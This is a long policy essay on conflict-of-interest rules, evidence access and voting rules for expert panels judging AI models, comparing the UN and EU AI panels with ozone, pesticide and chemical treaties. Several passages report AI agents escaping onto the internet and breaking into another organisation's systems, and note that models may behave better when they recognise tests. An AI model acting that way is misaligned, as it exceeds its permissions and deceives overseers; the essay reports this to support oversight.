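The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which dates from 1990, advises governments on whether substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals work and what they cost. Many members of its specialist committees came from companies that made or used the chemicals. Governments still relied on its advice to bring forward a series of phase-outs.

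Halons, for example, put out fires in computer rooms, aircraft and tanks without ruining the equipment, and in the late 1980s many fire engineers thought them irreplaceable. The halon committee, made up largely of such engineers, worked out that recycling the large amount of halon already stored in cylinders could supply the uses that had no substitute. In 1992 governments agreed to end production in developed countries by 1994. When some countries then asked for exemptions, the panel recommended none and the governments granted none for that first year.

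Company engineers recommended ending their own industry's supply of CFCs for several reasons. The panel's question was technical, and other engineers could check the answer. If one firm said that circuit boards could not be cleaned without CFCs, a member from a rival firm that already cleaned them another way could contradict it. Some members also gained from a fast phase-out, because their employers sold substitutes or wanted to avoid being the last firm using a banned solvent. Edward Parson (2003) argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* that working together on the committees to assess alternatives also helped the engineers solve one another's problems. Finally, the panel only advised, and governments decided how fast to phase out CFCs.

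The arrangement worked much less well for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries were to stop using it by 2005, except where a government could show that growers had no feasible alternative. The methyl bromide committee judged the requests for exemptions. The United States obtained exemptions for 2005 equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, more than all other countries combined received.

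The committee had trouble agreeing, and governments whose requests it cut complained about its methods. *From Precaution to Profit* (Gareau 2013) treats the exemptions as protection for American growers that undermined the treaty. A fumigant that works in Spanish soil may fail in Florida, so a member who wanted to defend an exemption could always find an honest technical reason for doubt. Each request also had the support of a particular group of growers with a lot to lose. In 2004 the parties rewrote the committee's procedures so that it had to use standard assumptions and explain its cuts, and in 2012 they gave the whole technology panel rules on disclosure and recusal. The American exemption still shrank to less than one percent of 1991 consumption by 2016.

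Pham-Kanter's result helps explain the difference. Ties to competing firms can offset each other, and the halon and solvent committees had competing firms with opposite interests. A panel can't create that balance just by inviting several companies.

In AI, whether industry members' interests balance out depends on what the panel is deciding. When the panel judges one developer's model, a member from that developer has a reason to clear it, and a member from a rival has a reason to find against it. When it sets a threshold for everyone, members from five rival developers may all want it high. Under the Montreal Protocol, some firms profited from strict rules. The nearest AI equivalents are companies that sell testing or safeguards, but there are few of them, and several have developers as their main customers. So the ozone panel is a good model for asking industry whether a test works, but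 not for letting industry vote on thresholds.

### The tools, from disclosure to exclusion

Disclosure is the easiest tool to use, and organizations handle it differently. The European Medicines Agency publishes members' declarations in a searchable database, WHO discloses interests around its meetings, and a standing committee of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews declarations confidentially. Confidential review can work if people already trust the reviewers, but outsiders can't check the result in a dispute like the one over glyphosate.

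Disclosing a tie to industry doesn't remove its effect, and can make it worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see the jar better. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those whose pay rose with the estimate suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose the incentive. The people taking the advice discounted it, but not by enough. This was a small experiment with coins, and real experts have reputations to protect, but it suggests that a panel shouldn't rely on disclosure alone.

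*Recusal* means stepping out of a particular decision because of a conflict of interest. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is stricter about it than most. According to EFSA's *Trusted science*, its experts declare their interests for the previous five years annually, and declare them aloud at the start of each meeting. If staff find a conflict, the expert misses that discussion, and the minutes record it. Twice a year, EFSA checks a sample of declarations for gaps. If an expert has hidden a conflict, EFSA can also review the opinions they worked on to see how much they influenced them. An AI panel should copy that last step, since its finding may already have stopped a product by the time a hidden conflict is discovered.

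A *cooling-off period* keeps people off a panel for a set time after an industry tie ends. EFSA's 2017 independence policy set it at two years for most industry ties and limited private money to a quarter of an expert's research budget in the relevant field. People who currently work for the food industry or hold investments in food companies face unconditional restrictions, regardless of their expertise.

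IARC, the cancer agency, lets people who have both critical knowledge and a conflict of interest attend its meetings as *invited specialists*. They can answer questions, but they can't draft the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Companies and other organisations can also send *observers*, who have an even smaller role. Christopher Portier was an invited specialist in the glyphosate review, and critics attacked him despite his limited role.

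The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a design for the UN AI panel, but the UN chose a different one. Under the proposal, the panel's core experts would have no direct ties to industry, companies would give their views through a separate advisory council, and each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties.

### The dispute over the UN AI panel

Four of the panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Other members work for AI developers outside the United States. Andrei Neznamov works for Sberbank, which trains its own language models.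 Leslie Teo leads the development of SEA-LION, a publicly funded Singaporean model, according to the United Nations. A small public project has much less to lose from a threshold than Google does, but its staff still build AI models.

The UN General Assembly's resolution on the AI panel requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when they apply, and to keep doing so once appointed. This improved on a June 2025 draft (UN, 2025), which only encouraged disclosure. But the resolution doesn't require the declarations to be published or mention recusal. The United Nations nonetheless says these disclosures keep the panel impartial. Oweke notes that governments set the conflict rules for the international panels on climate and biodiversity, whereas the AI panel's officers have to write the rules for their own panel.

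The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized its omissions in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They observed that the panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy that grew out of technology wealth) but didn't disclose the amounts, the conditions, or which support was cash and which was in kind. It also published no declarations of members' interests. The researchers said this was not evidence of capture, but they wanted full declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest with recusal rules, pooled funding that no donor could link to a particular report, and a firewall between the panel and its UN secretariat.

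Most of this would cost very little, and it's hard to see an argument against publishing the amounts. Pooled funding is harder to arrange because the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and invited voluntary gifts. The private sector may also give, as long as its gifts are made public. Under these rules, a developer could help pay for a panel that assesses it.

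The researchers declared that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that their publisher, Tech Policy Press, had received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can discount the criticism because of these ties if they wish, but the panel's readers don't have the information to do the same with its findings.

The UN has also given industry a separate forum. In July its telecommunications agency launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include the chief executives of Salesforce, Amazon and Nvidia, according to Common Dreams. This would be a good reason to keep companies off the scientific panel, but the agency also helps staff the panel's secretariat, so people could easily confuse the commission with the panel.

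On 21 September the panel issued its first thematic brief, about an incident in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and into another organisation's systems. A recusal rule would have helped, because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with it. The resolution doesn't specify whether employees of those companies may work on a brief about OpenAI, and readers can't tell whether any did. Nothing suggests that any of these employees behaved improperly.

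Three of the Umeå researchers, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief described OpenAI's failure of oversight as a mysterious fault in a model, and proposed technical fixes where ordinary legal liability would do. The passages they quote weaken this charge. The brief traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment, and it discusses civil liability, though it also stresses the difficulties. The dispute looks more like a disagreement among scholars than evidence of industry influence. The researchers' complaint about the panel's opacity is stronger, because publishing who drafted the brief and what interests they had declared would have allowed readers to rule influence out.

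Four days after the brief came out, the British outlet Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) names those companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Having a conflict of interest is not an offence, and nearly any panel of AI experts will have some, but the UN should have been able to explain how it had managed them.

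Ties to a company's funders are also weaker than ties to the company, and they don't always bias a panel member in the company's favour. For example, the donors to Yoshua Bengio's laboratory, LawZero, at its launch in 2025 included Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Both also fund a great deal of work on the dangers of AI, and Bengio is not known for being lenient with developers. A critic could use the same donations to argue that he is too soft on Anthropic or too alarmed about AI in general. A charter should require members to declare such ties, but to recuse themselves only if the funder's wealth depends substantially on the developer under review.

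### The EU's rule and the people who test models

None of the four company employees could sit on the EU AI panel. Under the European Commission's regulation, an expert must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider during the term, "which could affect" the expert's independence. The last clause may mean either that every job or contract with a provider disqualifies an expert, because any of them could affect independence, or that only those that could affect it do.

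The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) leaves the clause out and bars any employment or contract with an AI provider from the date of application. This is easier to apply but may go too far. The AI Act's definition of a provider covers anyone who puts an AI system on the market under their own name, even for free, so the rule could apply to a small firm or even a university that releases an app for reading X-rays. Under a strict reading, some ordinary professors would be ineligible because of their employer, which surely no one intended. The looser reading would keep them eligible, but the Commission would have to decide case by case, and whoever loses will say it decided for convenience.

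Another gap is that the EU does not automatically bar experts who own shares in AI providers. An earlier draft said that experts must not have "financial or other interests" in a provider, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) welcomed that phrase. The Irish Council wanted any declared conflict to disqualify a candidate. The final regulation dropped the phrase and kept only the bar on jobs and contracts. Applicants must declare holdings worth more than €10,000 or carrying at least 5 percent of the votes, and the Commission can then reject the applicant, keep the expert out of certain work, or require abstention on certain votes. But the declarations are public, which puts the EU well ahead of the UN.

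There is no cooling-off period either. The form covers the past five years, but a candidate could apply days after leaving a developer. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, less than a year before applications closed, and Jacob Hilton also used to work there. Both now sit on the panel and have criticised the company since leaving, so a two-year wait might have kept two well-informed sceptics off the panel. A charter with a cooling-off period should acknowledge this drawback.

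The rule is oddest when applied to evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. Another panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk, also on the panel, has worked at METR. Both organisations test frontier models with developers' cooperation. Some evaluators charge developers for this work, while others refuse payment but rely on developers for access and free computing. The regulation applies to the expert, not the expert's employer, so an evaluator's employee who has no contract with a developer can serve even if developers supply most of the evaluator's income, while a consultant to the X-ray firm can't.

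The form covers some of what the rule misses, because applicants disclose on it whether their research organisation has received support from anyone with an interest in the field. The secretariat then has to judge whether someone who works for an evaluator should vote on an alert about one of that evaluator's clients. It could exclude the people who know most about the model, or let them vote because the panel needs them. Either choice might be reasonable, but the panel would be better off with a rule that settled the question before anyone knew which model it concerned.

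### Three invented candidates

Here is such a rule for a threshold panel of 20.

Nobody may vote who has worked for a developer or personally taken its money in the past two years, or whose household directly owns its shares. Members whose employer or laboratory receives money, free computing or other support from a developer take no part in findings about that developer's models. A candidate whom this second rule would have kept out of more than a third of last year's findings cannot be a voting member, and at most five members may have ties that fall under it. Anyone ineligible under these rules may advise the panel as a named invited specialist, but leaves before it deliberates.

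Clause 4 is for decisions about thresholds that apply to all developers, where recusal doesn't help because no single developer is under review. Suppose the panel made 12 findings last year and three people now apply.

Leila Haddad has spent seven years at a developer, where she designs the novice trials for biological weapons. She may know more about these trials than anyone on the panel, but her salary and shares depend on the results, so clause 1 rules her out. As an invited specialist, she can explain to the panel why a trial with 100 people misled her company and what she would try next. If she leaves and sells her shares, she can apply two years later, when her knowledge will be somewhat out of date.

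Tomás Rivas tests models for an evaluation company. He owns no shares and has never taken a payment from a developer himself. But three developers are his company's clients, and their models accounted for 7 of last year's 12 findings. He would have had to sit out more than half the work, so he fails clause 3. A colleague at a smaller evaluator, whose only client accounted for 2 of the 12, would pass and only have to sit out those two. Rivas could fairly complain that the rule punishes him for working at the evaluator developers trust most. The panel could reduce this problem by paying evaluators itself, out of a fee that governments collect from all developers by formula, so that no developer chooses who gets the money.

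Ingrid Solberg is a professor whose laboratory has a budget of €2 million a year, including €150,000 of free computing from one developer. Her husband owns €6,000 of that developer's shares. A foundation that once invested in a rival developer pays for two of her doctoral students, and she has written newspaper articles demanding much stricter rules. Her husband has to sell his shares, and she would take no part in the one finding that concerned the developer. She only has to declare the foundation's funding, because its fortune doesn't depend on the rival. Her articles express opinions, which don't disqualify anyone from the panel.

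| Candidate | UN AI panel | EU AI panel | Rule above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haddad, employee of a developer | May serve after disclosure | Barred | Invited specialist |
| Rivas, evaluator with three developer clients | May serve after disclosure | May serve; Commission can restrict | Invited specialist |
| Solberg, professor with free computing | May serve after disclosure | May serve; Commission can restrict | Votes, with one recusal, once the shares are sold |

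The small tribunal that handles dismissals could apply the rule, and it should publish the reasons for its decisions. Neither the panel's own officers nor the authority that receives its findings should have this role.

The one-third limit is a judgement call with a drawback that governments should understand before they agree to it. If the only Eastern European model tester in the earlier example worked with Rivas, the panel would have to fill that seat from elsewhere.

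## Getting evidence that developers hold

Panel members with no ties to any developer still have to judge a model using evidence they mostly didn't collect. The developer ran the tests, kept the logs and knows which experiments it abandoned. If the panel sees only what the developer sends, the developer can steer its findings without influencing any member.

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) also wrote that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that assurance therefore depends mostly on "developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers who criticised the panel's disclosures, objected that the panel's own claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them.

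The report's references partly support the objection. The panel took its main chart of benchmark scores from the research group Epoch AI, which isn't a developer, although OpenAI paid to create one of the three benchmarks, FrontierMath. The sourcing is much weaker in a box on dangerous hacking abilities. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, traces the box to three references, two of them Anthropic web pages and the third a post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and participates in Anthropic's programme. The blog gets one detail wrong, because the panel cites only two of the three in its account of the software flaws. But several of the panel's most striking claims there have no reference, including the claim that a model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

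The blogger also complains that the panel ignored AISLE, which had reproduced some of Anthropic's discoveries with freely downloadable models. A flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it, so AISLE's result doesn't refute Anthropic's claim. But the panel's job includes recording scientific disagreement, so it should have mentioned the result.

Evidence from an interested party can be good if outsiders can check it. Mozilla's engineers fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Firefox's code is public, so other programmers can examine the fixes.

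Independent readers can also catch bad reasoning in a company's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on revealed little about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. Evidence that the company has left out is much harder to notice, as pesticide regulators have found.

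### Unpublished pesticide studies

Before a government approves a new weedkiller, it has to be fed to rats for two years to see how many develop tumours, and the manufacturer or a laboratory it pays nearly always runs that study. The pesticide meeting that assessed glyphosate warns readers that most of its evaluations rely on unpublished data owned by companies.

Regulators accept this partly because the company that will profit, not the taxpayer, pays for the tests. Regulators also receive the full study reports, often with data on each animal, which is more than most journal articles provide. The studies follow rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which require a written protocol, archived raw data and government inspections. These rules exist because in 1976 American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing companies, had been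 faking results. Dozens of countries now accept studies done under such rules, so companies don't have to repeat them on more animals.

Good Laboratory Practice makes it harder to fake a study, but it doesn't require a company to submit one. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies* (2023), by Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, found that companies had given American regulators 35 studies on whether pesticides harm the developing brain, but had not given 9 of them to the EU. European experts with no conflicts of interest could have read their complete files without learning that those nine studies existed.

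Pesticide companies mainly defend secrecy by arguing that rivals could use their studies to get competing products approved. American law handles this by letting members of the public request the safety studies if they sign a statement that they don't work for a multinational pesticide maker. In Europe, EFSA refused to release parts of the glyphosate cancer studies to four members of the European Parliament. In March 2019 the EU's General Court overturned the refusal, ruling that the public interest in information about emissions into the environment outweighed commercial interests.

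The EU changed its law that year, and since March 2021 EFSA has had to publish the studies behind an application early in its assessment. A company can keep only certain listed kinds of information confidential, such as details of its manufacturing process, and has to explain how disclosure would harm it. Companies and laboratories must also notify EFSA of a study before it starts, so EFSA can tell if one is never submitted. In exceptional cases, the European Commission can pay for its own study to check a disputed result.

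Disclosure lets both sides of a dispute work from the same data, even if it doesn't settle the dispute. After an industry review made public the tumour counts from company studies of glyphosate, Christopher Portier reanalysed them. In 2020 he reported more tumour increases than regulators had accepted, but his analysis didn't persuade them.

An AI panel should copy the rule on advance notice, since a developer that ran three trials with novices could otherwise send the panel only the most reassuring one. Developers test models constantly during training, so registering every test would be unworkable. The duty should cover only the trials they rely on to show that a model is below a threshold. A developer could still run practice trials privately and register one only once it expected to pass, and detecting this would require someone with access inside the company.

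### The EU's information request

The EU AI panel can request a developer's files only through the AI Office. Under the European Commission's regulation, a *rapporteur*, the member in charge of a particular task, must make the request, and at least a third of the panel must back it (20 members when all 60 seats are filled). The rapporteur must show that the task can't go ahead without the files and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to weigh the request against the developer's trade secrets, and it can refuse if it gives reasons. If it agrees, it may prepare a formal demand for the Commission to send.

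Companies have a strong reason to comply with the demand, because the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, for ignoring it or supplying false information. But only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, can read the files, and only for a limited time. Before they get access, the rapporteur must promise to use the files only for the stated purpose and describe how the group will protect them. The AI Office can still withhold the files if it foresees a security risk.

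These rules protect trade secrets well, but an alert needs votes from 31 members, and at least 28 of them would not have seen the files. The AI Office also helps run the secretariat that appoints the rapporteur, so the panel needs the Office's cooperation even to request evidence. A threshold panel should be able to demand evidence directly, and a court or tribunal should hear any objection from the developer.

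### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer, with access to its staff and internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses dangers that arise earlier. Its example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Models may also recognise tests and behave better during them, so records of their ordinary work inside the company can be more informative.

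In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading laboratories, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported giving them employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes an arrangement that gives six METR staff such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

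Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually precise terms. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to records of earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. OpenAI covers the computing costs but doesn't pay Transluce. OpenAI can request redactions of anything non-public, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.

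That last restriction is the most serious, because a developer's strongest models are often the ones it hasn't released. Other terms are worth copying. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its complete report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read the parts the public can't. An international panel would need someone entirely outside the company to read its complete report.

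In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The terms are still better than in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

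### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic this autumn is the best test so far of what embedded evaluators can find and what they can tell the public. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data to learn whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

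They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, barely a speed-up, to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

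METR estimated about twice the earlier rate for well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but that METR's staff disagreed on some points.

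Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and show in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

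Redaction doesn't have to be this heavy. The evaluator METR said that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But that pilot concerned the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, and how a company speeds up its research is much closer to a trade secret.

The public learned more about an earlier Anthropic report because METR had access to the private version. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was defensible,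 but it left out how close the number was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A panel with only the public version could not have discovered this, however independent its members were.

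Readers can still check part of the November assessment by using Epoch AI's published scores for released models to estimate roughly how fast Anthropic's public models have improved. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the answer depends on METR's choices. But the guess of 80 percent rests largely on interviews and internal records, so readers have to trust METR. Some readers have drawn strong conclusions on that basis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away.

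### State testing institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States soon followed with its own. In 2024 the two institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, under voluntary agreements. A state institute has an advantage over any charity because its staff can hold security clearances and know what a real weapons programme requires. They can judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is accurate enough to be dangerous or only sounds right.

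They are independent of companies but not of their governments, which may want a domestic company to succeed or a foreign one to fail. A government can also cut off everyone else's access to a model. Tucker and colleagues point out that an American directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its newest models worldwide for 18 days. Any international panel testing them at the time would have had to stop.

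Evidence obtained through different routes can also come from the same people. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to its home page it also partners with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. A panel that received matching evidence from all of these organizations might have only one source.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Publishing everything about the experiment on novices would be reckless, because the laboratory tasks and the most effective prompts would amount to a partial manual for the weapon. Anthropic defended its redaction of trade secrets partly on safety grounds, since a method that speeds up one developer would speed up the rest. But a company could give the same reason if it only wanted to protect its lead, or to avoid awkward questions weeks before selling its shares to the public, as Anthropic was planning to do. Nothing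 suggests that Anthropic acted in bad faith, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing what the company removed.

The developer therefore shouldn't decide alone what to keep secret. The charter could follow the EU's pesticide law and list the only acceptable grounds for secrecy, such as details that would help someone carry out an attack and methods that would help a rival. Avoiding embarrassment or protecting the share price would not qualify. Redactions made to protect trade secrets should also expire after a year unless the developer justifies them again, because training methods go out of date quickly.

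Jackson and colleagues recommend "tiered disclosure", which means showing different amounts of evidence to different groups. For a threshold panel of 20, five members could act as readers for each case and see everything. This is how it might work for the experiment on novices:

| Evidence | Public | All 20 members | Five readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes, success rates and confidence interval | Full | Full | Full |
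| List of registered trials, including abandoned ones | Full | Full | Full |
| Laboratory tasks and most effective prompts | One-paragraph description | Description and difficulty ratings | Full |
| Training methods, if the finding depends on them | Statement that they matter | Summary | Full |

The readers would sign a certificate, which the panel would publish with the finding. It would state what they saw, what they asked for and didn't get, whether the public evidence alone would support the finding, and whether any of them disagreed. The other 15 members would still rely on trust, as in the EU, but they could send the readers written questions. If a third of the panel still had doubts, five other members would read the same files.

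The panel should choose the readers at random from members without a conflict of interest in the case, so that a developer can't cultivate the same five people each time. It should also do its own security vetting of them. Countries generally reserve security clearances for their own citizens, so requiring an American clearance would let the US government decide who reads the evidence about American models. Where the evidence involves a government's own weapons secrets, the panel could ask institutes in two countries to run the same protocol separately and compare their answers.

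Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention also have to examine factories that have legitimate secrets. The treaty allows *managed access*, in which a plant can cover sensitive equipment while inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. The five readers could likewise choose test records from a complete index, so that the developer doesn't choose for them.

A developer may still refuse to show the five readers something the finding depends on. The panel should then treat the model as having crossed the threshold until the developer shows it to them. WTO judges have a similar power, since they can draw unfavourable conclusions when a government withholds information they have asked for. This rule will sometimes penalise a harmless model because its developer is very secretive, but the developer can end the penalty by letting those five people read its files.

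## Choosing the voting rule

Twenty competent people won't always agree about a model, even after the five readers have signed their certificate. The charter has to specify how many of them must agree to make a finding. That number also determines how many members a developer or government would have to win over to block a finding.

*Unanimity* means that every member votes yes. *Consensus* is slightly weaker because it only requires that no member formally objects, so someone who dislikes a decision can let it pass by keeping quiet. Both rules give every member a veto. A *simple majority* is more than half of the votes, or at least 11 out of 20. A *qualified majority* is any required share above one half, such as two thirds, or at least 14 out of 20.

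*Adoption by silence* can mean two different things. In the usual diplomatic version, the chair circulates a text and it passes unless somebody objects before a deadline, which amounts to consensus without a meeting. In the other version, the text passes unless enough members vote to reject it. The seabed authority uses this rule for mining plans. The WTO has an extreme form of it, under which members adopt a dispute ruling unless all of them, including the country that won, agree to reject it.

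The charter also has to specify which members count when calculating a majority. An alert from the EU AI panel needs a majority of all its members, so missing the vote has the same effect as voting no. Codex counts only yes and no votes, which allowed its hormone limits to pass with the support of fewer than half the delegations.

Most expert bodies with binding consequences involve two votes, in which experts decide a question of fact and states decide what to do about it. The experts are pooling their judgements, while the states are deciding whether to be bound, so the two votes can need different rules. Two treaties on dangerous chemicals make a useful comparison because they have similar institutions but different voting rules. Each has a review committee of 31 experts whom governments designate, and their member countries meet together in Geneva.

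### Chrysotile asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, covers trade in hazardous chemicals but doesn't ban any of them. When its member countries add a chemical to a list called Annex III, each country says whether it will accept imports, and exporters have to respect that decision. The review committee recommends a chemical after checking that regulators in at least two regions of the world have restricted it on adequate grounds. The member countries then decide by consensus, so a single country can block a listing.

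Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a fibre used in cement roofing and pipes. The World Health Organization says it causes cancer of the lung, larynx and ovary. The committee recommended listing it, and the member countries have agreed since 2006 that it meets the criteria, but they still haven't listed it.

The countries that object to listing chrysotile asbestos have changed. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* named seven in 2013, including Russia, India and Zimbabwe but not Canada. At the latest conference, in May 2025, 33 countries and the EU spoke in favour of listing and six countries spoke against (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*, 2025). Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, Kazakhstan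 called the evidence insufficient, and India, Laos and Belarus cited their economies. Belarus had just joined the convention and could already veto the listing at its first conference as a member. Listing is on the agenda again for the next conference, in 2027.

Countries that block listings under the convention do have an argument. A listing only obliges countries to share information, but the FAO's code of conduct treats every listed pesticide as highly hazardous, and governments have set a goal of ending the use of such pesticides in farming by 2035. Argentina says private certifiers also read a listing as a ban, which shuts its farmers out of some markets. If so, the list has gained consequences the treaty doesn't mention, much as Codex limits did in 1995.

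The evidence for these effects is thin, though. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), which reports on environmental talks, mentions an EU study of four pesticides that found little or no effect on price or availability. Chrysotile isn't a pesticide, so the study didn't cover it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), producer countries are responsible for almost all the remaining blocked listings.

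Supporters of listing have tried several times to allow voting. The members have never agreed on the voting passage in the convention's rules of procedure, and in 2023 and 2025 they put it off to the next meeting. In October 2016, twelve African countries proposed an amendment to let a three-quarters majority list a chemical. The ITUC, an international trade union body, reported that the International Chrysotile Association was lobbying against the amendment. The African countries withdrew the proposal in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*.

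The closest attempt came in May 2023, when Switzerland, Australia and twelve other countries proposed a second list for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference had failed to agree on. Countries that joined the new arrangement could add to this list by a three-quarters vote, and only they would be bound by it. The treaty already allows members to adopt amendments by a three-quarters vote "as a last resort", so the conference could, unusually, vote on the proposal.

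The opponents fought over procedure, spending two days disputing who should chair the working group. On the last day, Nigeria called for a vote. About thirty countries wanted to defer the matter to the next conference, many of them arguing that delegates hadn't exhausted every effort at consensus. Russia appealed twice against the president's ruling that the vote could go ahead, and the president won both secret ballots, with 90 and 95 of 141 votes. Then 92 of 132 delegations, or 70 percent, voted for the amendment, seven votes short of the number needed. The voting took six hours. At the close, Indonesia, speaking also for China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Guatemala, called the episode very serious and said it must not happen again.

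In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed that the conference drop any item it had failed to settle at three meetings. Blocking a listing three times would then have been enough to get rid of it. Allan and colleagues reported that several countries instead suggested a vote after three failures. Kazakhstan withdrew its proposal, and the conference listed two of the ten chemicals on its agenda. Consensus also affected elections to the review committees. Two countries blocked the nominations from Central and Eastern Europe, so the conference elected nobody from that region to either treaty's committee.

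### Endosulfan

The Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, allows votes by both its committee and its member countries. If the committee can't reach consensus, it can recommend listing a chemical by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. The member countries can then list it by a three-quarters majority.

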